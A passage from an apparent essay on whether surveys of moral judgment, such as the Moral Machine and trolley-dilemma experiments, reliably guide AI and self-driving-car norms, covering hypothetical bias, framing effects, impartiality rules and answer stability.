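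The charge is harder to answer when the agreement is hypothetical. Where no real agreement exists, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would let AI systems follow norms that people *would* accept. Whoever builds the simulation of that agreement then has great influence over what people are supposed to have accepted. Companies already have a large role in writing AI norms. Gabriel cites a 2019 review of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines, in which private industry had produced the largest share and Africa, Central Asia and South and Central America were underrepresented. The documents tended to use the same words, such as "fairness", but differed on what they meant.

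Wider participation would help, though Li warns that it puts the work on the communities concerned, and that groups with fewer resources for organizing may fare worse. It also takes time, so Levine and colleagues want to approximate negotiation in everyday cases. But they consider real negotiation especially important for new situations that affect many people and need a definite agreement. Deciding how self-driving cars should treat pedestrians is one such situation.

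## Do hypothetical answers predict real choices?

Most of the moral evidence available to AI developers comes from people who had nothing at stake. Visitors to the Moral Machine judged hypothetical crashes, and the people who discussed a chatbot's advice to a girl asking about abortion never met her. Their answers may still show what people would do in a real situation, but a survey can predict some aspects of real choices well and others poorly.

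Suppose 100 drivers in a town say whether they would stop for a stranger whose car has broken down. Seventy say yes, and when all 100 later pass a stranded car, 70 stop. The survey predicted the total correctly, but it may have been wrong about many of the individual drivers, because the 70 who stopped could be all 30 who said no and only 40 of those who said yes. In a second town, 40 of 100 drivers say yes, and all 40 stop, along with 30 of the other 60. This survey badly underestimated the total, but the drivers who said yes were more likely to stop than the others. In both towns, some people may think that stopping is right but know that they won't.

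Hypothetical answers need separate tests of how well they predict average behavior, how well they predict differences between individuals, and how well they capture moral judgments. Which test matters depends on the machine. Predicting the average correctly matters for a car that follows one policy for everybody, while an assistant that acts for one person requires predictions of how that person differs from others. A developer who wants to know what people think a machine *ought* to do may not need to predict anyone's behavior.

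### The mouse experiment

Psychologists have mostly studied this question with *sacrificial dilemmas*, in which harming some people would spare a larger number. In the standard example, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless somebody pulls a lever that diverts it toward one person on a side track. *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets, 2018) used mice as the potential victims because researchers can't run that experiment with people in danger.

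In one experiment, 208 students read ten written dilemmas and rated, from 1 to 5, how appropriate it would be to harm one person to save more. A week or two later, each student came to the laboratory alone and found an electroshock machine connected to two cages, one with five mice and one with a single mouse. An experimenter explained that the five mice would get a very painful but nonlethal shock in 20 seconds, unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse instead. In all, 192 students faced this choice. The machine never delivered a shock, and the students learned this immediately afterwards. Another 83 students read a description of the same scene and said whether they would press the button.

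Students facing real mice pressed the button more often (84%) than students who only imagined the mice said they would (66%), and the difference was statistically significant (p = .017).

Students' answers to the ten written dilemmas were also a poor guide to what each student would do with real mice. Among students who imagined the mice, each extra point of approval for sacrifice in the written dilemmas went with about twice the odds of pressing (odds ratio 2.14), the difference between a 66% and an 81% chance. Among students with real mice, the odds ratio was 1.35, the difference between an 84% and an 88% chance, and was not statistically distinguishable from no effect (p = .41). Measures of empathy and psychopathy didn't predict the real choice either. Bostyn and colleagues concluded that research on hypothetical dilemmas has "little predictive value for actual behavior".

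The written answers predicted how students made the real choice and felt about it, though apparently not what they chose. Students who had approved more of sacrifice pressed the button sooner, had fewer doubts about their decision and felt less uncomfortable.

It is also unclear how real the choice seemed to the students. When asked afterwards how sure they had been that no shock would come, they answered 55% on average. Only 12 had been completely sure, and leaving out the most skeptical students did not change the results. Still, a student who thought the mice had about an even chance of being hurt was making a choice partway between hypothetical and real.

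### Objections to the mouse experiment

The journal published several commentaries in 2019, two of which reanalyzed the data. Plunkett and Greene (2019), in *Overlooked Evidence and a Misunderstanding of What Trolley Dilemmas Do Best*, noticed that for each written dilemma, students had rated both how appropriate it was to sacrifice the one and how appropriate it was to refrain. A student who rates both options 4 has no clear leaning, while one who rates them 4 and 1 does. Plunkett and Greene therefore subtracted one rating from the other and got an odds ratio of 1.56 for the real choice (p = .077). They also repeated a calculation comparing how well two hypotheses fit the data, which had favored "no link" over "some link" by 5.6 to 1 in the original analysis. With the subtracted score, the ratio was almost exactly even.

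In their reply, *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?*, Bostyn and Roets (2019) object that subtracting discards information, because someone who finds both options acceptable gets the same score as someone who finds both appalling. They also think it matters little in practice whether the study found no effect or a small, nonsignificant one.

The published figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.7 to 2.7 around the odds ratio of 1.35. That range includes both no relationship and the 2.14 from the imagined mice. Evans and Brandt made this point in another commentary. They directly tested whether the written dilemmas predicted the imagined choice better than the real one, and found no significant difference. Bostyn and Roets accept the calculation but reply that the study was far too small for that test, since it had less than a 50% chance of detecting even a medium-sized difference.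 Both sides are right, so the mouse experiment has a clear finding about averages but an inconclusive one about individuals.

The two findings would be consistent if the laboratory simply made everyone more willing to press. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, a critique of the leading theory of moral judgment, suggests this kind of explanation, which decision researchers call a *response bias*. Suppose students' leanings toward pressing are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and each student presses if their leaning is above some threshold. With a threshold of 34, 66% press. If real mice lower it to 16, 84% press, but the students' ranking by leaning stays the same. A developer could correct for a uniform shift like this, much as Morikawa's rail forecasters allowed for biases found only in survey answers. Such a correction would not work if the real mice had changed the ranking, and 275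 participants are too few to tell which happened.

Colman, Gold and Pulford (2019), in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, doubt that the students believed the shocks were real, because Milgram's famous obedience experiment also used fake ones. Bostyn and Roets reply that students have to decide before the timer runs out, so whether a shock would really have followed cannot affect how believable the setup is. That is correct, although students might be less suspicious from the start in a laboratory with a reputation for honesty.

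Plunkett and Greene object more broadly to using trolley cases as personality tests. Most people approve of pulling a lever to divert the trolley but disapprove of pushing a man off a footbridge to stop it, and psychologists want to know why the same person answers so differently. The cases can help explain moral judgment without measuring anyone's character, just as an optical illusion can teach us about vision without measuring anyone's eyesight. This defends the dilemmas as a tool for psychologists, but it gives little support to a developer who wants to use the answers as instructions for an AI.

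### Shocks to people and payoffs to strangers

Later experiments found more of a link between hypothetical answers and real choices. In *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, Bostyn, Gouwy and colleagues (2025) replaced the mice with people and the fake shocks with real ones. Their 794 participants, across two studies, first answered traditional dilemmas. Bostyn recounts in *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality* that two weeks later, each entered a room where three people sat with electrodes on their wrists. Two of the three would get a painful but safe shock unless the participant walked up to the third, looked them in the eyes and pressed a button on their shoulder.

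This time, the hypothetical answers did predict the real choices. The paper calls the prediction moderate, and Bostyn's essay calls the connection "only very modest". By either description, hypothetical answers are related to conduct, but not closely enough to justify letting a machine decide for Marta based on her questionnaire answers.

Participants then watched the shocks and faced the same choice again, with the same three people. About a third switched, mostly to share the pain fairly. One participant explained, "I consciously decided to do the opposite of what I had done before." Others gave reasons outside the usual contrast between saving more people and refusing to do harm. Some thought two people suffering together at least had each other, and some wanted to leave the matter to fate.

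According to Bostyn, knowing a participant's first decision was no help in guessing the second. That sounds odd if two-thirds of them repeated it, but it can happen when one option is much more popular than the other. If 79% of people press the button each time, and their two decisions are unrelated, about 33% will switch. So even a real choice can be a poor predictor of the next real choice, and it would be unfair to expect more of a questionnaire. The switches weren't careless, either. Many people had a rule about taking turns, which no single case could have revealed. (How often people change their answers when nothing has happened in between is a separate matter.)

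The study also tested whether physical distance from the potential victims or the victims' gender affected whom participants were willing to harm, and found no significant effect of either. By contrast, Kara-Yakoubian (2026) reports in *Physical distance shapes moral choices in sacrificial dilemmas* that in hypothetical dilemmas, people are less willing to sacrifice someone who feels physically close. Distance may affect hypothetical choices more than real ones. But the null results don't rule out an effect, since one as small as Moral Machine participants' preference for sparing women over men could go undetected in a sample of a few hundred.

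*Consequential Ethical Dilemmas* (Dickinson, 2026) put money at stake, which made it possible to test many cases. The 301 participants saw a trolley heading for bags of money, each representing another participant's $1 bonus. They could let it destroy the bags on the main track or pull a lever to divert it into those on the side track. Across 15 cases, each track held between zero and five bags. Dickinson then drew a group and a case at random. One member's choice in that case determined which of the others kept their bonuses, but did not affect that member's own.

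Four to five years earlier, these participants had all answered hypothetical trolley dilemmas about human lives. Those who had always chosen the smaller loss of life were 13 percentage points more likely to choose the smaller loss of money in every case where the numbers differed (one-tailed p = .003). Those who had ever let more people die by doing nothing were 18 points more likely to let more bonuses disappear in the same way (p = .035), although only about one participant in twenty ever did this.

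It is impressive that the link lasted four years, but in half of the cases behind the 13-point figure, one of the tracks was empty. Sending a trolley down an empty track to save five bonuses poses no dilemma, and someone who doesn't do it may just not be paying attention. When both tracks had bags on them, so that saving some people's money meant destroying other people's, the earlier answers raised the probability by only 7 points, which was not statistically significant (p = .058). There was also little variation left to predict, because about 87% of participants chose the smaller loss in all of those cases. As with the mice, personality traits that had correlated with the hypothetical answers mostly failed to predict the real choices. A short test of whether people stop to check an intuitive answer predicted those choices more reliably.

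Dickinson, writing after Bostyn's group had published a replication of the mouse experiment, describes the results of the mouse research as mixed. The best summary of the three designs is probably that people's answers to trolley problems help predict what they will do, but that a particular choice depends mostly on other factors.

### Money and votes

Economists have compared hypothetical and real payments for decades. They call the difference *hypothetical bias* and usually report it as the ratio of what people say they would pay to what they do pay. Suppose one group of parents says they would give an average of $27 each toward a safer school crossing. A similar group, asked for the money on the spot, gives an average of $20 each. The ratio is 27/20, or 1.35.

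*A Meta-analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy, Allen and colleagues, 2005) found that, across 28 studies, the median ratio of hypothetical to actual valuations was 1.35. An earlier meta-analysis by List and Gallet (2001) found that people overstated their valuations by a factor of about three on average. The two figures are closer than they look, because a few studies with very large ratios can raise an average while barely changing a median.

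If every parent overstates what they would pay by a factor of 1.35, a town can divide their answers by 1.35 and get the right budget. If some exaggerate fivefold and others not at all, the corrected total may still be right, but the town will be wrong about which parents care most. A choice such as "spare the child" has no amount to divide, so it matters more whether people exaggerate equally about each option. Parents who overstate their support for a crossing and for a speed camera by the same factor will still rank the two correctly.

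Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto (2015) tested whether survey answers match real votes in *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior*. For years, some Swiss municipalities let residents vote on individual foreigners' applications for citizenship. Voters received an official description of each applicant, which included details such as origin, age and education, so the researchers knew both what voters had read and how they had voted. The researchers then showed people from the same population invented applicants described in the same terms, and compared how much each characteristic mattered in the survey and in the votes.

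The survey predicted the votes well. The best version, a conjoint analysis in which people compared two applicants side by side, came within about two percentage points of the votes on average. For example, if coming from a particular country reduced an applicant's support by ten points in the actual vote, a survey with a typical error would have estimated a drop of between eight and twelve points.

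This result is encouraging for the Moral Machine, which uses the same method, though with volunteers instead of a representative sample. But the result concerns the average effect of each characteristic and does not show that a given person answered the survey as they had voted. It also supports the survey only as a way to predict votes, since the votes themselves may have been prejudiced.

I suspect the Swiss survey succeeded largely because the real decision was so much like a survey.

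The Swiss voters read a few lines about a stranger and marked a piece of paper, much as the survey respondents did later. The students with the mice could see the animals and had 20 seconds to decide. A citizen who helps choose a policy for self-driving cars will be closer to the position of the Swiss voters, which is a reason to trust surveys more as guides to policy than as predictions of what Marta would do at the wheel.

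### The direction of the gap

People sometimes claim to be nicer than they are. FeldmanHall and colleagues (2012) studied how much money people would give up to spare someone else mild electric shocks. According to Colman and colleagues, participants said they would give up more than they did when the shocks were real. The overstated donations to the school crossing would fit the same pattern.

In the sacrificial dilemmas, though, the person choosing gains nothing either way, and real choices have differed from hypothetical ones in both directions. Before the mouse experiment, Colman's team gave British and Chinese participants a choice about meals for children in a Ugandan orphanage. Five children would each lose a meal unless the participant clicked a switch, which would make one other child lose a meal instead.

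| Choice | Said they would act | Acted |
|---|---|---|
| Shock one mouse to spare five (Bostyn and colleagues) | 66% | 84% |
| Take one child's meal to save five, British participants (Colman and colleagues) | 91% | 80% |
| Take one child's meal to save five, Chinese participants (Colman and colleagues) | 73% | 49% |

Making the choice real made people more willing to harm one to spare five in the mouse study but less willing in the meal study, and selfishness doesn't explain either result.

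Colman and colleagues suggest that the *hot–cold empathy gap* may explain the results of the mouse experiment. People who are calm underestimate how much strong feelings will change their choices, and a student reading about mice is calmer than one watching the timer. Bostyn and colleagues suggest that people may also refuse to do harm in hypothetical cases partly because refusing makes them look good. Neither idea explains why participants held back when real children stood to lose a meal.

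Bostyn and Roets think the two experiments differ too much to compare directly. The meals existed only because of the study, so the children benefited whatever participants did, and the consequences came weeks later and on another continent. The shocks threatened animals in the same room. Any of these differences might matter, and so might the wording of the questions. Until researchers vary these factors one at a time, a developer who wants to correct survey answers about harm does not know whether to adjust them up or down.

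### Judging an act and predicting one's own

When the students who imagined the mice answered the question "Would you press the button?", they were predicting their own behavior. Colman and colleagues point out that most trolley researchers ask whether an act is morally right, and that Bostyn's team never asked this about the mice. Someone can answer the two questions differently without being confused. For example, an ethicist may think eating meat is wrong and still expect to eat it.

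Colman's team did ask about right and wrong in a later version of the meals experiment. Some participants could save five children's meals by clicking a switch, and others by dragging a photo of one child into the path of the threat, which imitates pushing the man off the footbridge. Significantly more people judged it permissible to click the switch than to drag the photo, but there was no significant difference in how many did each. People who judged the act right were still more likely to perform it, so moral judgment seems to have been one of several influences on what they did.

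People's moral judgments, as well as their choices, can change when the case is real. In *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real* (Gold, Pulford and Colman, 2014), the potential victims were quiz participants who could lose their winnings. People who faced the actual situation judged it differently from people who read about it. So a developer who asks people what is right, rather than what they would do, still cannot assume that their answers would hold in a real situation.

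Białek, Turpin and Fugelsang (2019), in *What Is the Right Question for Moral Psychology to Answer?*, defend hypothetical dilemmas on different grounds, arguing that they are well suited to studying what people expect of others. Hardly anyone will ever have to decide whom a trolley kills, but everyone judges people who make hard decisions and uses those judgments to choose friends and politicians.

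This argument applies even better to machines than to people. Marta will never have to act in place of a self-driving car's software. She will read about the car's crashes in the news, decide whether it behaved acceptably, and perhaps vote for someone who promises to ban it. A survey measures her opinion of what the car should do, and that opinion is not insincere just because she would have swerved the other way herself. But it might change if she saw a real crash or knew that her answer would determine what cars do. None of these experiments tested either possibility, because the participants were choosing their own actions, not a machine's.

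### An experiment with a real AI system

A decisive study would have people set the policy of a working AI system, with real consequences for somebody. The consequences wouldn't have to be electric shocks. The food charity in the WeBuildAI project could host the study, because some organization has to go without a delivery however people vote.

Researchers could tell a random half of the voters that their comparisons will control next month's deliveries, and tell the other half, truthfully, that theirs are for practice. Comparing the halves would show whether they favor the same organizations on average. A few weeks later, the practice group would choose again for real, which would show whether the people who cared most about, say, distance in the practice round still did when their choices counted. The other group would also choose again, because how often they change their minds limits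 how well any questionnaire could predict their choices. Everyone would also say which organization in each pair ought to get the food and which they would pick if they were driving the van, to separate judgments about what the machine should do from forecasts of their own behavior.

The study would need about 350 people in each group to have the customary 80% chance of detecting a shift from 60% to 70% in support for one option. Comparing how well answers predict individuals' choices would require more people, roughly 1,500 per group to tell a correlation of 0.2 from one of 0.1. That is why neither the mouse experiment nor a charity with a few dozen voters could settle the question.

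Researchers cannot ethically stage a crash in which somebody must die to see whether people choose as they said they would. The closest test for self-driving cars would involve ordinary risk. A company could ask passengers how many minutes they would give up so that the car leaves cyclists more room, then offer them that setting some weeks later on a trip when they are running late.

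## How much does the wording of the question change the answer?

The wording of a survey question can change the answer. Suppose an accident at a nuclear plant threatens 600 people, and one plan would save 200 of them and let 400 die. People are more willing to choose that plan over a gamble when it is described as saving 200 than when it is described as letting 400 die. A *framing effect* is a change in judgment caused by describing the same facts differently. If people's views about machines were this sensitive to wording, a developer could get almost any answer by rewording the question.

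### The option the Moral Machine left out

Every crash in the Moral Machine made visitors choose one group to save. Bigman and Gray argued that this format could hardly detect a wish for equal treatment. In their main study, 2,352 people in the United States and Britain said how self-driving cars should choose between two groups. About half, picked at random, had to name the group to save, while the rest could also tell the car to treat both groups equally. When the choice was between men and women, 87.7% of those who had to name a group saved the women, but 97.9% of those who could choose equal treatment chose it. About 77% chose equal treatment when the choice was between children and elderly people. Where it was offered, equal treatment was the most popular answer to seven of the eight questions, all except whether to save more lives or fewer.

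The two figures for gender are compatible. A forced choice shows which option people prefer but not how strongly, and someone with almost no preference still has to act on it when the victims differ in no other way. In the Moral Machine, where visitors could also decide by age, number of victims or the traffic light, they spared women only 56% of the time.

Bigman and Gray imagine a version of the website that forces visitors to choose between black and white victims. Their choices might reveal a racial bias, but they would not show that anyone wants to share the road with cars that act on it.

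In their reply, Awad and colleagues objected to the wording of the new option. The first two options were for the car to "kill" one group and save the other, whereas the new one was for it to treat their lives equally and didn't mention killing. They wrote that it would be just as accurate to say that the car should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people", and presumably far fewer people would choose that.

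Bigman and Gray had already tested a less flattering version of the third option on 843 Americans, in which the car decides whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Awad and colleagues compared the two studies and found that support for equality was 16 to 27 percentage points lower with this wording on half of the questions. Support fell from 77% to 61% for age, but only from 98% to 93% for gender.

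Wording may not explain the whole drop, because the two studies also sampled different people. The first used British and American samples chosen to resemble each country's population, and the second used Americans from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Separating the effects of wording and sample would require a study that randomly assigns the two wordings within one group of people.

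Bigman and Gray also asked 993 Americans which of two cars should be allowed on the road. About 90% chose a car whose decisions depended only on features of the situation, such as the number of victims, over one whose decisions also depended on age, gender and status. This is strong evidence against using all three personal features together, but it doesn't settle what people think about age alone, because someone who wanted to spare children without favoring executives had to reject the second car.

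### Half a million people who answered both ways

Marta gave the pollster a rule about age and then broke it when she saw a drawing. The Moral Machine collected the same two kinds of answer in the opposite order. Visitors first decided 13 crashes, and then could open a page with nine sliders, one for each dimension. The age slider ran from a baby to an elderly person, and setting it in the middle meant the car should ignore age. Awad and colleagues published the final settings of 585,531 visitors in their reply.

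On eight dimensions, the slider settings broadly matched visitors' choices about crashes. The most common setting was away from the middle for species, number, age and crossing legally, where visitors' choices had shown strong preferences. For the four weakest preferences, the most common setting was the middle, which meant equal treatment.

Social status was the exception. In the crash scenarios, visitors favored high-status characters about as strongly as they favored people crossing legally, but the most common setting on the status slider was equal treatment. Awad and colleagues suspect that an implicit bias explains the difference.

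This is the clearest available comparison between case judgments and stated rules. The same people gave both answers in one sitting, about the same nine dimensions, and neither answer had consequences. The gap on status therefore can't come from a difference in samples, which could explain a disagreement between two surveys, or from a difference in stakes, which could explain a disagreement between a survey and behavior.

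The agreement on the other dimensions is less impressive because each slider started at the program's rough estimate of that visitor's preference, based on the crashes they had just judged. Leaving a slider alone therefore counted as agreeing with the estimate. More than 99% of visitors moved at least one slider, but only about a third moved the least-adjusted one. Awad and colleagues found a similar pattern when they counted only the visitors who had moved each slider. This makes the agreement more convincing, but people who adjust a number they have been given often stop too close to it.

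Status doesn't have this problem, because visitors had to move away from their starting point to produce the gap. For age, the starting point may have made the preference for the young look stronger, much as leaving out the word "kill" may have made equality look more popular in Bigman and Gray's study. Starting each slider at a random position would have shown how much the starting point mattered.

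### What "equally" tells a car to do

An instruction to treat people equally is also incomplete. Suppose a car with failed brakes is heading for a woman and can avoid her only by hitting a man. It could ignore their gender by staying on course, which would kill the woman. It could also choose at random, or stay on course in one such crash and swerve in the next. None of these rules takes gender into account, but the woman's chance of survival depends on which one the car follows.

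Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, therefore replace equality with *impartiality*, which only means that certain facts about people must not influence the decision. The car still needs a rule for deciding what to do. The study's 102 participants were asked to choose between a child and an elderly person, a doctor and a homeless person, and a man and a woman. Each pair appeared three times, each time with a different impartial rule as the third option.

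Participants chose the impartial option 68% of the time overall, with 76% choosing it when the rule was inaction, 67% when it was random choice and 61% when it was alternation. Paulo and colleagues think inaction appeals to people because it doesn't involve a deliberate decision to kill someone. Everyone answered all nine questions, so some participants must have wanted the car to ignore personal traits when the impartial rule was inaction, but to pick a victim by age, gender or status when the impartial rule was alternation.

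The three ways of offering equal treatment gave these results:

| Wording of the third option | Chose it for men and women | Chose it for young and old |
|---|---|---|
| Treat their lives equally | 98% | 77% |
| Decide without considering personal features | 93% | 61% |
| Follow a specific impartial rule (average of three) | 90% | 41% |

For gender, nearly everyone chose equal treatment under all three wordings. Most people also chose it for status, with 85% in Bigman and Gray's second study and 74% in the newer one. For age, the wording may change which side has the majority. The 41% comes from 102 people, so it could be off by almost ten points either way, but even 50% would be far below 77%.

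The lower figure, 41%, also fits the Moral Machine results better. Awad and colleagues note that visitors who wanted cars to ignore age could have ignored it in their own answers, since every crash also varied something else. A visitor who ignored age would spare the younger group about half of the time, but visitors as a whole spared it about 75% of the time. If half of them ignored age, the other half would have had to spare the young every time to reach that average, so at most about half can have ignored it. It is therefore possible that 41% wanted age-blind cars and answered accordingly. If 77% wanted them, many must have gone against their own rule when they saw the drawings, as Marta did. This comparison is only rough because the two websites attracted different people.

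Some combinations of rules make more sense than any single one. Paulo and colleagues describe a car that will kill a mother and her child unless it swerves left, which kills only the child, or right, which kills only the mother. Choosing at random among the three options would kill both a third of the time. The car could instead rule out going straight, because that causes a needless death, and then choose at random between left and right.

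### Random choice and other extra answers

Random choice has attracted more research than the other impartial rules. According to Paulo and colleagues, De Freitas and Cikara found in 2021 that people felt less moral outrage at cars that chose victims at random than at cars that deliberately killed members of a particular group. Participants objected to deliberate killing even when the victims were outside the group they favored. Paulo and colleagues suggest that people accept a lottery because it is impartial, not because they find it attractive in itself.

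But some people choose a lottery even when the options differ only in how many people they save. Bodenschatz, Uhl and Walkowitz (2021), in *Autonomous systems in ethical dilemmas*, had students in Germany earn money by doing a tedious task. Some students then had to cancel either one person's earnings or two other people's, or let a computer pick at random. When real money was at stake, 46% of 50 deciders let the computer choose and 48% canceled one person's earnings. When the choice was hypothetical, 35% of 52 deciders let the computer choose. With groups this small, the difference between 46% and 35% could easily be due to chance.

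In a later survey by the same team, 31% of 389 Americans wanted a car to choose at random between killing one pedestrian and killing two. Choosing at random is impartial, but over 100 such crashes it would kill about 150 people, while always hitting the single pedestrian would kill 100. In another case, an algorithm had to send the only available specialist either to a patient aged 50 with a 75% chance of survival or to one aged 59 with an 85% chance. Of 372 participants, 51% preferred a random choice. A survey without that option would have recorded these participants as favoring one patient or the other.

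People may also give one answer about what they want and another about what is fair, so a developer who asks only one of these questions could miss the difference. In *Do Moral Robots Always Fail?*, a survey of 330 people, slightly more respondents said they preferred decisions based on ethical rules, but respondents rated random decisions as the most just and morally right.

In a 2021 online survey, 406 people judged crashes that differed in the number of people and the color of the traffic light. They could answer swerve, continue or "no preference", and chose "no preference" in 19% of cases. This extra answer doesn't necessarily measure a wish for impartiality, because someone with no preference may be content with any outcome, while someone who wants impartiality may object strongly to a car that takes people's ages into account. Participants who were given only 15 seconds per crash were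 more likely to choose swerving.

### The meanings of "truthful"

Surveys about chatbots have a similar problem with words that nearly everyone likes. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analyzed open-ended instructions, two to five sentences long, that 1,500 people from 75 countries wrote to tell an AI model how to behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and no other value reached 25%.

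Most people who asked for truthfulness used only words such as "factual" or "accurate", but those who explained what they meant wanted different things. Some wanted a model to collect all sides of a question and let them decide. Others wanted it to rely on reputable sources or expert consensus, and a smaller group mentioned scientific procedures such as peer review. A few wanted facts even when they are unpopular, and objected to "political correctness" or censorship.

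Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether a popular supplement cures colds, and nearly all experts say it doesn't. The chatbot could follow the experts and say no, or it could give every side equal weight and present the manufacturer's case as well. Readers who wanted the expert view could reasonably call the second reply misleading. Either reply might satisfy someone who had asked for a "truthful" model. A survey asking people to rate the importance of factuality from 0 to 100 would not reveal this disagreement, even if everyone chose 100.

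Participants also disagreed about whether a model should seem human. About 15% mentioned this, and of those, 57% wanted it to and 33% did not. Some attached conditions, such as that a model should never sound human unless asked to. A developer could follow that instruction as written, but averaging people's ratings for "human-like" would lose the condition.

Open questions have framing effects too. The instructions mentioned professional help and storytelling as situations in which a model might behave differently, and many participants then brought up those same situations. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also warn that the answers record whatever came to mind first. Only 2% of participants asked for privacy, but this doesn't show that the other 98% don't care about it. The percentages are also rough because two people who independently sorted a tenth of the answers into categories agreed only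 moderately (a kappa of 0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

### Experts are affected too

In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman (2012) report that the order of moral cases affected philosophers' judgments about as much as other people's. They tested this with pairs of familiar cases, such as the switch and footbridge versions of the trolley problem. Those who saw the footbridge case first were more likely to judge the two acts alike.

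The order of the cases also influenced which general principles philosophers accepted afterwards. One was the doctrine of double effect, which holds that using someone's death as a means is worse than causing it as a side effect. Order affected their views on some principles but not others. Still, asking people for rules instead of case judgments does not avoid the problem, especially if they have just judged a series of cases. The Moral Machine's visitors, for example, judged 13 crashes before they reached the sliders.

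Schwitzgebel and Cushman's larger study, *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, included 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Participants judged trolley cases, as well as rescue plans described by either how many people would live or how many would die. To see whether reflection would help, the researchers told half of the participants to consider other versions of each case and other ways of describing it, and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering.

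None of this reduced the effects. Philosophers were as susceptible as the other academics to both wording and order, including those who already knew the problems, claimed expertise on them or said they had held a stable opinion beforehand. According to *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2021), a guest post on the philosophy blog Daily Nous, later studies have confirmed the order effects.

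This weakens the case for having ethicists review and correct public opinion. But fifteen seconds is a very short time for reflection, and a panel that meets for several days might do better. It could also compare different wordings side by side, which individual participants did not do.

### When a framing effect makes an answer unreliable

Schwitzgebel and Cushman see their results as a challenge to optimistic views about philosophical expertise. A stronger conclusion would be that developers should dismiss moral judgments about cases altogether. The argument would be that the order of two questions has no bearing on whether diverting a trolley is wrong, so a developer has little reason to trust a judgment that changes with the order.

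This inference ignores how many answers change. A framing effect undermines a conclusion only if it is large enough that it could change the conclusion. Irrelevant features of a scene can also affect people's estimates of distance, but most people still judge distance well enough to park a car.

In Bigman and Gray's figures for age, 77 people in 100 chose equality under one wording and 61 under the other. If we assume that the two samples were alike, at least 16 people in 100 would give different answers to the two versions. As many as 62 could, if 39 dropped equality and 23 others took it up. For gender, support went from 98% to 93%, so at most about one person in ten would change their answer. This change of wording therefore has little effect on people's opposition to choosing victims by gender, however unstable their views on age may be.

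Some judgments about trolleys are also more stable than others. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's earlier study, the order of the scenarios changed people's views of the switch case more than their views of the footbridge case. Imagining oneself in the car can shift an answer without reversing it. In *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas*, Frank and colleagues found that people who took the passenger's perspective were more willing to sacrifice the pedestrian than people who took the pedestrian's. Even so, most people who took the passenger's perspective preferred to sacrifice the passenger.

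It also matters whether two wordings describe the same thing. "200 will be saved" and "400 will die" describe the same outcome, so a person who answers them differently has made a mistake. "Stay on course" and "alternate" are different policies, so accepting only one of them is consistent. Much of the gap between 77% and 41% for age may come from people finding out what equal treatment would involve. If so, the 41% figure is better evidence of what they would accept, because a car has to follow some specific rule.

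### Questions that produce usable answers

A developer can reduce the effect of wording before collecting any data. Every option should describe what the machine will do and who may be harmed, in equally blunt terms. If one answer mentions killing, they all should. People who want the machine to ignore a trait need a way to say so and a choice of rules for what it should do instead. Asking "What should the car do?" and "Which policy would be fairest?" as separate questions would distinguish people's preferences from their judgments of fairness.

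Researchers should also write several versions of each question, assign them at random, and vary the order of questions and the starting positions of any sliders. They can then apply Bernheim and Rangel's rule, which keeps only the rankings that no accepted version of the choice reverses. Applied to majorities instead of one person's choices, the rule would support a ban on choosing victims by gender. It would leave age undecided, so the German ban on using age depends on its supporters' moral and legal arguments. Multiple versions require more participants, which is an obstacle for a survey of 102 people, but the Moral Machine had over two million visitors and could have tested a hundred wordings on 20,000 people each.

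When people's rules conflict with their judgments about cases, someone should show them the conflict and ask which answer they want to change. For example, a visitor to the Moral Machine who set the status slider to the middle could have seen the crashes in which she had saved the executive, and said whether she had made a mistake or had a reason the slider left out.

When people say they want a chatbot to be truthful, its developer should ask what they mean. The developer could show them two replies about the supplement, one that follows the experts and one that gives both sides equal space, and ask which is more truthful and why. The people who write a behavior specification would learn much more from a few such answers than from another thousand votes for "truthfulness."

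## Do moral judgments hold across time and cultures?

People don't always give the same answer twice, even when the wording stays the same. *Test-retest stability* is how often a person gives the same answer when asked the same question later. Surveys about machines rarely measure it, because in most surveys each person answers only once. The Moral Machine could hardly have measured it, since almost no visitor saw the same crash twice.

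### The same person asked again

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, gave 288 people, nearly all of them British, six sacrificial dilemmas and repeated them six to eight days later. Participants rated each sacrifice from 1 ("definitely should do it") to 7 ("definitely should not do it"). Between the two sessions, 49% of ratings changed and 14% crossed the midpoint, meaning the participant switched sides. The share who switched ranged from 8%, in a dilemma where a surgeon could kill a healthy patient for his organs, to 20%, in one where a visitor to a chemical plant could divert poison gas from five workers to one. Because 54% of participants switched sides on at least one dilemma, a few unusually fickle people do not explain these results.

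Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, collected many more answers from fewer people. Their participants chose which of two invented patients should receive a kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 pairs of patients, including six that appeared in every session with their details in a new order. The larger of their two studies included 52 people who had answered at least half of the questions. On three repeated pairs where nearly everyone agreed, participants gave their own usual answer 99% of the time. On the three that divided people, they did so 86% to 88% of the time. Only five of the 52 never changed their answer to any repeated pair.

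We can't compare these percentages directly with Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's. Someone who picks patient A in 86 sessions out of 100 gives her usual answer 86% of the time. But two of her answers chosen at random agree only 76% of the time (0.86² + 0.14²).

Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main reason participants changed their answers. They took longer when they departed from their usual choice, averaging 13.7 seconds instead of 9.1 on one of the disputed pairs. They also changed their answers more often when the two patients were nearly equal on the features that mattered to the participant. Someone who finds two patients about equally deserving may pick different ones on different days without having changed her mind. Boerstler and colleagues point out that the patients will care who is chosen, so a hospital would still need a fair way to break the tie.

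### What unstable answers do to a model

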